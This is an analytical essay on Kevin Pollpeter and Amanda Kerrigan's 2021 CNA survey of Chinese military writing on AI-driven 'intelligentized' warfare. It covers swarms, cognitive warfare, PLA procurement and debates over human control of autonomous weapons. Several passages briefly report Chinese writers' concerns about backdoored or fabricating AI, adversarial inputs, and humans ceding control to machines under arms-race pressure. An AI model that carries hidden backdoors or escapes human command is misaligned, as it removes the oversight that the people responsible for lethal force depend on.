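# Kevin Pollpeter on the Chinese military's thinking about intelligentized warfare

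## Pollpeter's career and how he reads Chinese military sources

Kevin Pollpeter is an American analyst of China's military and space programme. He reads what Chinese officers and scholars publish in Chinese and tries to work out how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, expects to fight. Most of his work concerns outer space. In October 2021, however, he and Amanda Kerrigan, then both researchers at the American research organisation CNA, published *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey of 52 Chinese articles about a future war dominated by artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) translated the PLA's term for such a war, *zhinenghua zhanzheng*, as "intelligent warfare", though "intelligentized warfare" is clumsier but closer to the Chinese. The broader term "military intelligentization" covers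 any military use of AI, including logistics.

### Career

Pollpeter trained as a Chinese-language linguist and has a bachelor's degree in China studies from Grinnell College and a master's in international policy studies from the Monterey Institute of International Studies. CNA's staff biography, *Kevin Pollpeter, Ph.D*, lists his jobs before CNA as researcher at RAND, deputy director of the East Asia Program at the consultancy Defense Group Inc., and deputy director of a University of California project on innovation and technology in China. He was working at CNA by December 2016. An older CNA profile from about that time, *Kevin Pollpeter*, describes him as a doctoral student at King's College London. He had his doctorate, in defence studies, by April 2023, when he testified to a congressional commission on China.

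The titles of Pollpeter's publications suggest that much of his work is about space. At Defense Group he wrote for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, on China's first space station and its 2011 white paper on space. Two biographies from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Kevin Pollpeter*, from his California years, and *Dr. Kevin Pollpeter*, from 2023, both list his subjects as space and information warfare. His 2023 testimony in *PRC Space and Missile Capabilities* (Pollpeter, 2023) was about space, as was a study of whether the United States can deter Chinese attacks on satellites (Pollpeter, Barrett and Herlevi, 2025). Congressional staff still use his older work. The House Science Committee's *Strategic Trajectories*, the charter for a December 2025 hearing, cites *China Dream, Space Dream*, which he co-wrote.

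AI is a smaller part of his output, but his interest in it predates 2021. The older CNA profile lists "Autonomy, AI and Drones" first among his areas of expertise, and in February 2017 he spoke on a hearing panel about China's counterspace, unmanned and AI weapons.

He has since left CNA. In July 2024 the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force think tank, announced him as its new Director of Research and welcomed him as "a fellow Marine". He still held the post in the second quarter of 2025, when he appeared under that title on the Mitchell Institute's podcast *China In Space*, which *CASI Quarterly update #2 for 2025* (2025) lists among the quarter's events. It is less certain whether he holds the post now. *CASI Quarterly update #1 for 2026* (2026) has only a short note on personnel, which says things are "up in the air".

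The 2021 survey dates from Pollpeter's time in the China and Indo-Pacific division of CNA (Center for Naval Analyses), which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Will Have a Tough Time Deterring All Chinese Attacks in Space* describes as a federally funded think tank. CNA issued the survey as a research memorandum, cleared for public release, with a notice that it contains CNA's "best opinion" at the time. It is therefore advice from an organisation close to the US military, not a statement of US policy.

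### From mechanized to intelligentized war

PLA theorists sort modern war into stages, and the idea of intelligentized warfare is hard to understand without the earlier ones. For much of the twentieth century, war was mechanized. Machines replaced human strength, and success depended on the range and mobility of tanks, ships and aircraft and the destructiveness of their ammunition. In the 1990s, war began to become informatized. Networks joined the separate platforms into what the theorists call a "system-of-systems", and winning depended mainly on gathering information and denying it to the enemy.

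Drawing on Chinese sources, Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe intelligentized war as the step after informatized war, with AI taking over some of the jobs that information systems had helped people to do. The difference is one of degree as much as of kind. The PLA does not wait to finish one stage before starting the next. In November 2020 China's defence ministry said that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization and made significant progress in informatization", which amounted to an admission that informatization was incomplete while planning for intelligentized war was well under way.

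Xi Jinping, China's leader, gave the political signal for the third stage on 18 October 2017, when he called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization" in his work report to the 19th Party Congress. Party congresses meet once every five years, so a phrase in the work report is unusually important, and military authors could be expected to take it up.

### The 52 articles

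Pollpeter and Kerrigan wanted to know what they did with it. The two researchers searched articles published from the day of the speech to 1 December 2020 for the terms "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization", and kept 52. They then coded each article by theme and topic.

All 52 articles came from six outlets with ties to the Party, the government or the PLA. The *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the armed forces, supplied 69 percent, or about 36 articles. *Study Times* supplied 9 percent, *China Social Science News* 8 percent, *China National Defense News* 6 percent, and *Science & Technology Daily* and *China Youth Daily* 4 percent each, or about two articles apiece. Authors at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute for military science, wrote over a quarter of the sample.

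The report gives numbers for a few of the themes it coded. Of the 52 articles, 34 mention human-machine teaming, the division of military tasks between people and autonomous systems, and 31 mention data, algorithms or computing power. About a fifth discuss the future battlefield. The report states many of its other findings in words like "most", "some" and "a minority", and it has no codebook for readers to check them against.

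The search terms excluded any author who thought AI overrated and never used either phrase, and the start date meant that everyone in the sample was writing after the country's leader had endorsed the idea. These choices more or less guaranteed Pollpeter and Kerrigan's finding that Chinese discussions treat AI and autonomy as important to future war. Their evidence of disagreement is more informative, because nothing in the design would produce it. If authors in official newspapers contradict one another on a subject the leader has endorsed, the PLA probably has no settled position on it yet.

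Several of the 52 articles also share an author or a series, so together they represent fewer than 52 independent views. Chen Dongheng wrote or co-wrote three of the texts in the footnotes, and Li Dapeng, Li Minghai and Yang Wenzhe each wrote or co-wrote two. At least three more belong to a single series on military data that the Academy of Military Sciences ran weekly in the *PLA Daily* in the autumn of 2019, and some writers contributed to more than one instalment. The report's wording can hide this overlap. In one passage, Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote "one writer" on algorithms, computing power and data and then "another writer" on the same three things, but both quotations come from *China Youth Daily* articles by Li Dapeng.

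Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite articles by Chai Shan and Li Minghai for the view that machines cannot replace human creativity, and three pages later cite the same articles for the view that machines will push people out of decisions. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a writer can believe that people matter most now but will matter less in the future. But it means that "most writers" and "a minority" can't be counted as separate groups.

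### Citations from outside the sample

Several footnotes cite sources that do not fit the method. The most important cases concern cognitive warfare, operations meant to change what an enemy perceives, believes or decides. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report a prediction that falsifying or blocking an enemy's data will become more common in intelligentized war. Their only sources for this are two articles in the journal *China Military Science*, one from 2014 and one from the first issue of 2017. Both articles predate Xi's speech and have titles about conflict in cyberspace, and the journal is not among the six outlets. A third source, on "winning without fighting", appeared in the *PLA Daily* on 17 October 2017, one day before the sample begins.

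The last case hardly matters, but the other two matter a little. Chinese authors were clearly thinking about attacks on data and perception, but these two articles show that this thinking began before the talk of intelligentized war. The passage reads as if AI made it prominent, which the articles cannot show.

The survey also contains clerical errors. Two footnotes cite a 1998 essay by Wang Gungwu on Chinese migrants overseas, presumably because someone picked the wrong Wang from a list of references. One of these footnotes is the only source for the claim that a Chinese author wants humans to control autonomous weapons at every step of a combat decision. This is the strictest position on human control in the survey, and readers have no way to trace it. Elsewhere, one article appears under two different authors' names, Chong Zhiqiang and Dong Zhiqiang, with the same title, date and web address.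 These errors do not change the general picture, but they are a reason to check the Chinese original before relying on any single sentence.

### Newspapers and real weapons

Pollpeter and Kerrigan acknowledge a larger limit, which is that the ideas in these articles "may not represent official policy". Because newspapers are not research publications, the opinions in them also may not match what the technology can do. They add that their report may not reflect the AI systems the PLA is actually building or fielding. The warning is needed, since one author in the survey, citing unnamed media reports, asserts that the US military used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make a large number of Iraqi insurgents surrender, and that Russia has a "zombie gun" for controlling thoughts. A survey of opinion has to include such claims, but they are not reliable evidence of what weapons any country has.

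On 2 November 2021, CNA launched a second product, the biweekly newsletter *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, which dealt more with hardware than the first. The first issue led with the Zhuhai Airshow, where a Chinese state company showed the FH-97, a drone that many observers thought closely resembled the American XQ-58A Valkyrie. It also covered new Chinese rules on algorithms and data, and crewless boats that the US Naval Institute had spotted in satellite pictures of a base near Dalian.

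The newsletter's writers worked largely from press reports and company claims, and sometimes caught problems in them. For example, they reported a figure of about 161 billion yuan for China's entire AI market in 2020, then pointed out that a provincial report gave a figure of 269 billion yuan for Zhejiang's AI industry alone that year.

The newsletter is a CNA publication, and only issues that name Pollpeter as author should count as his. The first issue promotes the 2021 survey and credits it to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, but that credit applies only to the survey.

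### Is the *PLA Daily* worth reading?

A survey that takes more than two thirds of its material from one army newspaper depends on that newspaper being informative to outsiders. Lyle Morris, an analyst who has played the Chinese side in unclassified wargames at RAND and elsewhere, doubts that it is informative enough. In *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, Morris (2026) writes that American planners keep asking how China would respond if the United States moved its forces in a certain way or struck a certain place. To answer them, an analyst needs the PLA's doctrinal texts, the books in which its institutions set out how to plan and run a campaign. Morris writes that these are becoming scarce or outdated as the PLA reorganises. He considers recent journals and newspapers, the *PLA Daily* in particular, a poor substitute because they are either vague about the wartime use of AI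 and autonomous systems or full of political jargon. As a result, he argues, analysts end up guessing, and the weaker ones assume that the PLA thinks as they do.

New Chinese rules further restrict what people can post online about the military. On 8 February 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China issued measures against spreading undisclosed military information, including weapons tests, drills and deployments, and the structure and combat capabilities of units.

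The articles Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed date from 2017 to 2020, before the new measures. Essays on the nature of future war do not obviously fall under the ban, so someone could probably repeat the survey today, though checking the essays against real units and equipment has become harder. Morris's main complaint does not undermine the survey's account of which ideas are in circulation, since a newspaper written by and for the military is reasonable evidence of that. The complaint does apply when Pollpeter and Kerrigan go on to infer what the PLA may do in a war with the United States, because a *PLA Daily* essay does not show that any commander has read it, let alone trained for what it describes.

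In early 2026, the Jamestown Foundation made a good case in its journal *China Brief* for reading the newspapers anyway. Its writers acknowledged that information is much harder to get under Xi than in earlier decades, but argued that enough remains to support evidence-based arguments and that Party and state media are still critical sources. Their example was the investigation of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two members of the commission that runs the armed forces. They objected that few of the analyses after the announcement seemed to come from people who had been following official sources daily. On this view, a controlled press is useful when read steadily over time, because a change of wording can mean something even when a single article does not. Morris's position is similar, since he wants the US government to resume publishing translations of foreign military news, articles and textbooks.

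Some authors in the press may also be closer to official doctrine than a newspaper byline suggests. In February 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported on a Chinese text by Chai Shan that calls intelligentized combat the inevitable future of air warfare. CASI had translated the text and judged that it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". A Chai Shan also wrote one of the *PLA Daily* articles in the 2021 survey, on how to win an intelligentized war. The shared name alone does not prove that they are the same person, but if they are, at least one of the survey's newspaper writers was close to official thinking.

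## What Chinese military writers mean by intelligentized warfare

In the 52 articles Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied, PRC writers expect an intelligentized war to differ from an informatized one mainly in speed and scale. They think armies will process far more information, decide much faster, and leave more of the fighting to autonomous weapons.

Much of this fits the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat decisions, in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. In an informatized war, a network carries a radar picture to a command post, where officers work out what it shows and how to respond. In an intelligentized war, AI would do some or all of this work. The side that completes the loop first can act again while the other is still responding to a situation that has changed.

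A *PLA Daily* article from January 2025, published too late for the survey, gives a more concrete picture. In it, Gao and Chen, of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, propose an "order-dispatch" model of attack that works rather like a taxi app (quoted in Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, RAND, 2026). Commanders issue a list of targets in real time instead of assigning them to particular ships or aircraft in advance. A decision-support system then compares what each available weapon could do, assigns each target to one of them and coordinates the strike.

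### Data, algorithms and computing power

The data, algorithms and computing power that so many of the articles mention are, for PRC writers, the three foundations of intelligentized warfare.

The data includes satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and records of an enemy's past behavior. An army needs it first to train its AI and then, during the war, to supply the AI with current information. Algorithms turn the data into something a commander can use, such as the identity of a ship, a forecast of its course or a ranked list of ways to attack it. Computing power determines how much data the algorithms can handle and how quickly, so it limits how fast the whole force can act.

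Each foundation is of little use without the other two. A good algorithm trained on peacetime data may misread an enemy who behaves differently in war, and a good answer is worthless if the computers produce it ten minutes late. An enemy's data and computers are therefore worth attacking. Wang and colleagues cite two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University who worry that an adversary could strike China's computing centres or power plants.

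### Lone wolves and swarms

Pollpeter and Kerrigan list four types of operation that PRC writers expect unmanned systems to carry out. In a "lone wolf" operation, one machine carries out a mission alone. In a "Trojan horse" operation, as the name suggests, a machine gets into position unnoticed before it acts. A "swarm" is a large group of machines that share information and divide up the work, so it can carry on after losing some of them. In a "mothership swarm", a larger craft carries the small machines towards the target and releases them, which helps overcome the short range of small, cheap drones.

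PRC writers disagree about how big these forces should be. Some expect large swarms to overwhelm the enemy by numbers. Others think AI will favour smaller, more efficient units, because a few well-informed soldiers and machines could do the work of a large formation. The two views are compatible in principle, since a unit can have fewer people and more machines, but a military that relies on swarms needs factories that can replace thousands of drones, while small units call for spending on better sensors and software.

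Later writing tends to emphasise large numbers of weapons. In 2024 Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District described cheap drones, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles that would coordinate among themselves and attack in numbers too great for the defence to stop. Wang and colleagues, who quote Zeng, found PLA researchers working on how a swarm plans its route, keeps formation and divides up targets. They also point out that China leads the world in making cheap drones, an advantage if quantity turns out to matter more than quality.

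### Cognitive warfare

PRC writers describe cognitive warfare as a way to exploit an enemy's reliance on information. The attacker first breaks into a network or deceives its sensors, then falsifies or blocks some of the information. As a result, the enemy's AI builds a wrong picture of the battlefield. Because the software combines many sources, one false input can distort seemingly unrelated conclusions.

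The false picture then reaches the commanders, who either believe it and make bad decisions or suspect it and have to stop and check, losing the speed that AI was supposed to give them. In both cases the attacker gets through the OODA loop first. At its most ambitious, the theory holds that an enemy who can no longer tell what is happening may give up without much of a fight.

One PRC writer gives the example of an attack by 13 drones on Russian forces in Syria, which the 2021 report dates to December 2017. According to this writer, the Russians took control of six of the drones. This is a real military technique but a weak example of cognitive warfare, because taking over a drone defeats a machine without requiring anyone on the other side to believe anything false. The Russians also had to deal with the other seven drones some other way. The case does support the first step of the theory,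 that an army can interfere with the signals an enemy's machines depend on.

The unsupported stories about brain-control weapons are an extreme version of the same idea.

### The weaknesses Chinese authors admit

PRC writers do not treat AI as a sure way to win. Some admit that an intelligentized force depends on electricity and working networks, and would lose much of its strength if either failed. They also admit that corrupted data could mislead it, which leaves the PLA open to the same deception it hopes to use on others. Finally, AI tends to do well in situations that resemble its training but may fail in new ones, which are common in war.

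Chinese specialists who write for one another discuss these problems more. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Of these, 59 discuss barriers to developing or fielding military AI and related technology. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16.

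Chinese military writers worry a great deal about data. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA still keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data of its own, and several writers doubt that exercises are large or intense enough to replace it. Even a real battle might not help much, because data is hard to label reliably in the confusion, and an AI trained on wrong labels will make errors.

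Communications are another serious problem, especially for mass swarms. A remote-controlled drone needs a link to its operator, and drones in a swarm also have to share data with one another constantly while the enemy tries to jam them. Long-range data links are difficult, perhaps impossible, to set up under water. Some writers want more autonomy so that machines can manage without a link, but others doubt that AI is trustworthy enough. They object that nobody can explain why a neural network reached its answer, that an adversary can fool it with specially designed inputs, and that no army can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

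Most of the writers Bresnick studied also believe that the United States is ahead. Researchers at Tsinghua University called China's military AI "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement.

The Chinese writers Bresnick read sound more worried than those in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's 2021 survey, but the search terms may explain part of the difference. Bresnick looked for articles that paired AI or machine learning with words such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", and people who write about those subjects tend to think about what could go wrong. Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for the Party's own slogans, which cautious writers had less reason to use. The writers' specific complaints are more useful than their tone, and the two groups largely agree about networks, bad data and inflexibility.

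These doubts continued after 2022. In PLA publications from 2024 and 2025, Wang and colleagues found warnings about hidden backdoors in AI systems, about AI that makes things up, and about "information cocoons", in which officers see only what the software shows them. One article predicted that AI would "change the nature of the fog of war" rather than remove it. Other writers worried that too few officers understand AI well enough to use it.

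### Does the PLA have a doctrine for it?

Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that there was "no official understanding" of intelligentized warfare and no settled doctrine for fighting it. Writing in the online magazine War on the Rocks in June 2020, Michael Dahm had similarly described an "ongoing debate" inside the PLA.

Citing the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, Mayer (2025) argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the matter was settled earlier. Mayer writes that the textbook made intelligentized warfare "the dominant paradigm of future conflict" and codified AI, autonomy, big data and cognitive operations as essential to China's strategy.

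If that is right, the 2021 report was out of date when it appeared. The university released the textbook in August 2020, more than three months before the survey period ended, but Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched six news outlets and would not have picked up a book. A textbook for senior officers is also better evidence of official thinking than an essay in the *PLA Daily*. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, which introduces an English translation of the textbook, calls it a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy.

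Still, "codified" is too strong. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's comparison of the 2017 and 2020 editions, *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, warns that the textbook is "not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking" and that its influence on PLA leaders is almost impossible to gauge. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021) also found new material on intelligentization in the 2020 edition, but took it as a sign that the PLA had "only just begun" to deal with the subject in its authoritative teaching materials.

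Mayer's short article gives no page numbers for its claims about the textbook, although the argument depends on exactly what the textbook commits the PLA to. The article links to the institute's English version, a machine translation, so the precise wording is also open to question.

The best evidence against Mayer dates from almost four years after the textbook came out, when Bresnick wrote that the PLA had still not released official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that its definitions remained "purposefully vague". Officers seem to have learned from the textbook that a new kind of war was coming, but little about how to fight it.

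China's 2021 five-year plan makes intelligentization an official goal, ordering the armed forces to speed it up together with mechanization and informatization. The PLA also has a "core operational concept", multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps to find and strike the weak points in an enemy's military system. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) takes this description from the Pentagon. Pollpeter and Kerrigan were right that there was no public doctrine for intelligentized war as a whole, though there may be a secret one. But they understated how much the leadership had already decided when they wrote that there was "no official understanding".

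### What the PLA is buying and using

For the same CSET study, Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals (invitations for companies to bid for work) from January 2023 to December 2024. Many closely match the theory of intelligentized warfare. The PLA asked for software to combine data from different sensors, find ships and submarines, and help commanders choose what to do. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

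The requests also include tools for cognitive warfare. One is for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, store them in a searchable library and swap the faces of people in videos. Another is for a large language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse possible targets. These tools are meant to affect what people believe, so they are much closer to the usual meaning of cognitive warfare than the hijacked drones in Syria.

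The figure of 9,000 includes many modest requests, so it does not by itself show a military transformation. "AI-related" covers virtual reality, smart manufacturing and data collection as well as AI itself, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Many of the budgets are small, and the deadlines are often only three to six months away, which they reasonably take as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They say they do not know whether any of the proposals led to a working system, and that measuring adoption was beyond the scope of their study. Other researchers would struggle to check the details, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

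RAND's study comes closer to showing how the Chinese military uses AI. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, drawn from 16 academic journals and the military press. They found units in several parts of China reporting that they use AI to manage warehouses and supplies, and many accounts of AI in education and simulated training. They found "only conceptual discussions" of faster OODA loops and machines that fight as a team, and no evidence of concrete applications. PRC writers consider these the most important parts of intelligentized warfare.

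Publicity may partly explain this gap. Chinese media rarely cover weapons in as much depth as military logistics, and an army has good reasons to publicize its warehouses while keeping its drone swarms secret. There are also signs of progress since the period RAND reviewed. In January 2026, state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had tested a system that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. That is far more than the 80 in the procurement request, but a test by researchers does not show that combat units have the system or could use it under jamming.

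Both studies rely on evidence that is now well over a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so the PLA may be further along than either could show. In the public record up to mid-2025, the PLA was experimenting with almost everything the PRC writers had imagined, but was visibly using only the less warlike applications.

In April 2024 the PLA dissolved its Strategic Support Force, so one expectation in the 2021 report has failed, at least in form. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had expected the force to become more important in intelligentized war. This was sensible, because the PLA had set it up during the reforms that began in 2015 to oversee space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. According to Bresnick, three new forces replaced it: the Information Support Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Aerospace Force.

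The work remained at least as important. Xi attended the founding of the Information Support Force and called it a key pillar of the PLA's network information system. In June 2025 the force got its own university, where future technical officers can study big data and "intelligent vision". Pollpeter and Kerrigan probably identified the skills the PLA would value but misjudged which organisation would have them.

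## Whether humans will stay in control of the machines

Most of the 52 articles mention human-machine teaming, but the term can apply whether the human or the machine is in charge. A drone might find a target and wait for an officer's order, or the officer might do little more than supply the drone with fuel and data. According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, most PRC writers expect people to stay in command, while a minority expect machines to take over. They found that the writers agree least on how far down the chain of command human control should reach.

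### Why most writers expect people to stay in charge

People will always have to invent, build and manage the machines, and this is the simplest argument that humans will stay in control. But it is weak evidence about who controls a weapon in battle, since people also design landmines and nobody decides when a particular mine goes off.

A better argument for human control is that war is a contest between people. A government fights to make another government accept something, and destroying the other side's robots helps only if it changes what the people there are willing to do. Someone has to make the political judgment of how much pressure is enough and when to stop. This is a good reason for people to control the aims of a war, but a weaker reason for them to choose every target.

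PRC writers also argue that machines are good at the science of war but not the art. Li Xu, one of the firmest defenders of human command in the survey, writes that the PLA's own history shows weaker forces beating stronger ones through flexible strategy, which he says a machine could not imitate. Ma Rongsheng adds political belief, heroism and daring to the list of things machines cannot imitate. Li also thinks that every intelligent weapon has an "Achilles heel" and that people are best at finding it. These arguments have some merit, because an opponent who has studied an algorithm may learn to predict it, and a commander who does something strange can then beat a faster enemy.

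But this argument is the most likely to go out of date, because it depends on what software can do. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports on a *PLA Daily* article whose author still maintained that AI works within fixed algorithmic limits and often lacks originality, which is a poor description of current AI.

All these arguments draw on a Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that weapons are important in war but people, not things, are decisive. The idea suited a poorly armed revolutionary army, and it still suits the Party because if conviction wins wars, political education is a military asset. Several authors in the survey refer to the teaching directly, and Wang Yang and Zuo Wentao apply it to AI, writing that technology "will never automatically become a tactic for defeating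 the enemy".

A writer in an official newspaper would find it awkward to contradict this teaching, so the size of the majority is weak evidence of what officers believe. Jia Yushu, a civilian academic, had more freedom. In *现代化战争中的人和装备* (2020), an essay on people and equipment in modern war, Jia accepts the teaching as abstract philosophy but complains that Chinese thinkers treat it as sacred dogma and make themselves ridiculous when they apply it to practical problems. Jia wants them to start by stating which people they mean. If the engineers who train the software count, people could remain "decisive" in a war in which no officer approved any shots.

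### Why some expect the machines to take over

The minority's main argument is that humans will be too slow. Dong Jianmin writes that the battlefield will change too quickly for the human brain to take in. For example, an officer who needs a minute to read a report could not respond in time to a missile that arrives in thirty seconds. Other writers expect AI to cut the time for some decisions to milliseconds or less.

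According to a writer in the *PLA Daily* (2021), the OODA loop shrank from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and almost no time in the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, where the same drone could find a target and strike it. The writer concludes that decisions based only on a commander's experience now look dull and slow. But the figures seem to describe how long an army took to find and hit a target rather than how long a general took to plan a campaign, and people still gave the orders in all five wars. The figures therefore support letting machines make quick tactical decisions, but not letting them run whole wars.

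In 2016 Google's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that rewards long-term planning. Li Minghai, of the PLA's National Defense University, argues that neural networks will keep improving themselves until they can make strategic decisions in war and take people "out of the loop". Machines now support human decision-making, but he expects those roles to reverse eventually. Others in the survey object that Go players can see the whole board, while commanders have to work with missing and contradictory information.

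Some writers say the change is already under way in intelligence work. One contrasts informatized war, which has a "human in the loop", with intelligentized war, which has "data in the loop" (*PLA Daily*, 11 February 2020). In the second, machines would do most of the searching and sorting, and people would assist them.

Humans could lose control of the machines without anyone wanting that to happen. A writer in the *PLA Daily* of 7 May 2020, discussing the dangers of military AI, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Every major power might be safer if all of them moved slowly, but none dares fall behind, so they adopt systems they know to be unreliable. The writer also warns that human supervision could weaken or disappear at every level from tactics to strategy. This is the minority's best answer to the Maoist teaching, because people who are capable of commanding may still give up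 command if they fear defeat.

Other authors besides Chai Shan and Li Minghai appear on both sides of the argument. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite six articles to describe the view that machines will take over, and five of them also appear in their footnotes on why people will stay in charge. The exception is an article by Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen.

Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, clears up the contradiction about Li by explaining that the same article describes three kinds of decision. In the first, people and machines share the work, and people make the high-level decisions that need some artistry. In the second, a "cloud brain" connects scattered units and plays a central role in command. In the third, which depends on much better technology, neural networks make strategic decisions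 with no human involvement. Li therefore agrees with the majority about the near future and with the minority about a more distant one.

### Which decisions would go to machines

PRC writers mostly agree that people should decide when to start a war, how to plan it and when to stop. They disagree about lower-level decisions.

Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences make the clearest proposal in a 2019 *PLA Daily* article, which Iida summarises and the 2021 survey does not cite. They divide command into three levels. At the tactical level, which includes choosing a target and giving permission to fire, they would give AI command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, because people react too slowly. At the campaign level, which covers planning operations and allocating forces, AI could take over part of the work. At the strategic level it would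 only assist. People would keep control of personnel, of when combat starts and ends, and of any weapon that could cause mass casualties, however good the technology became.

Yuan and colleagues make exceptions at the tactical level, where they say people should command directly if an action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment. These exceptions could cover almost everything in a war over Taiwan, so the proposal might permit very little autonomy, or commanders in a hurry might ignore the exceptions. The levels are also hard to separate. If an air defence system shoots down an aircraft without human approval, it may start combat whose timing a person was supposed to decide.

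The Party has its own reason to keep people in charge at the top. Its rules allow only its Central Military Commission to mobilise the armed forces, and an AI that could do so would break them. The South China Morning Post reported on an AI "commander" that was built by a team under the engineer Jia Chenxing and confined to a PLA laboratory. It also reported that drones and robotic dogs at the front were getting more freedom to move and fire, while people kept command at headquarters. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises a magazine article about PLA-linked scientists working on lethal drone swarms that would fight in cities with minimal human oversight.

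### One attack under two kinds of control

One author in the survey apparently wants people to control autonomous weapons throughout the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Dong Wei and Gao Kai would have people deploy the forces, set the targets and missions, and define success, then leave the reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment to the machines. The table shows how each view would apply if a PLA unit sent out drones to destroy an enemy's mobile radar.

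| Step | Strict control | Broad delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | A commander assigns an area to search | A commander sets the area, the type of target and what counts as success |
| Observe | An operator directs the drones and watches their video | The drones search and share what they find |
| Orient | Software marks a vehicle as a possible radar and an officer checks it | Software identifies the radar |
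| Decide | A commander approves this particular attack | Software chooses the moment and the drone |
| Act | An operator fires and examines the damage | A drone strikes, and another follows if the radar still works |

Suppose an ambulance parks beside the radar after the drones have left. Under strict control, someone could see it and call off the attack, unless the enemy has jammed the video link, but the radar may drive away while the officers confer. Under broad delegation, the strike is faster and needs no link, but the survival of the people in the ambulance depends on whether the software can recognise an ambulance and has been given a rule about them.

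A third arrangement puts a human "on the loop", watching the machines and able to stop them. Its value depends on how much time the human has to step in. If the software identifies and attacks the radar within a second, the supervisor has no time to stop it.

A commander in the right-hand column could truthfully claim to have controlled the attack, since the drones carried out the commander's orders. The finding that most PRC writers favour human control is therefore compatible with very autonomous weapons. Pollpeter and Kerrigan recognise this when they write that most of these writers expect only limited control at the tactical level.

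There is little evidence for the left-hand column. The footnote for the author cited for strict control leads to Wang Gungwu's essay on Chinese migrants. The real author may be Wang Ronghui, whose article is in the survey's references and who, as Iida reports, believes people will keep the initiative in war no matter how AI develops. But this is a guess, because the references include several other authors named Wang.

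Of the positions with a traceable source, Li Xu's is the strictest. Li wants commanders at all levels to make decisions personally and issue the combat orders, and calls total autonomy for machines "a disaster for the whole human race". Li accepts that autonomous systems might eventually be able to run without human control, but insists that only people may decide when and how to use them.

### Killing and responsibility

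Of the 52 articles, 11 raise ethical problems. Several writers worry that machines could kill indiscriminately, because a machine may fail to tell civilians from soldiers and lacks the compassion or guilt that might make a soldier hold fire. It could therefore break the rules that protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded. Chen Dongheng and Li Xinan claim that civilians made up a third of the deaths in recent American drone strikes overseas. Even if the figure is right, it is an odd argument against autonomy, because people ordered those strikes.

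A second worry is that people will become numb to killing. Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang cite research that people grow bolder and more violent in a virtual world, where they do not feel the fear or pain of death. They fear that operators will treat war as a video game. Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu write that a "rain of bullets" may shrink to a line of code. The problem comes from remote control as much as from autonomy. Having people command from behind the lines, as many PRC writers in the majority want, would make it worse.

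The third problem is whom to blame. Zhao and Zhang list controllers, arms dealers, programmers, purchasers, field commanders, maintainers and even the weapons. Wu and Qiao warn that if so many share the responsibility, nobody will feel very guilty.

In January 2018, Chen Cong proposed assigning responsibility according to what the AI does. If a system has to act too fast for people to take part, as in some air defence, its developer is liable. If people and machines work as a team and the people make the decisions, they answer for human error. If the AI only supplies data, simulations or predictions, the commander is responsible for what follows.

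The scheme is clear, but it has gaps. In the air defence case, it leaves out the officer who chose to switch the system on near a civilian flight path. It also gives armies a bad incentive, because they could reduce their own liability by automating more. The rule for human error does not settle who is at fault if an officer reasonably trusts a machine that turns out to be wrong. If AI had authority over air defence, as Yuan Yun proposes, the scheme could leave no one in the military responsible for the deaths of an airliner's crew. Some PRC writers want international rules for such cases, though few suggest what the rules should be.

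### What has changed since the survey

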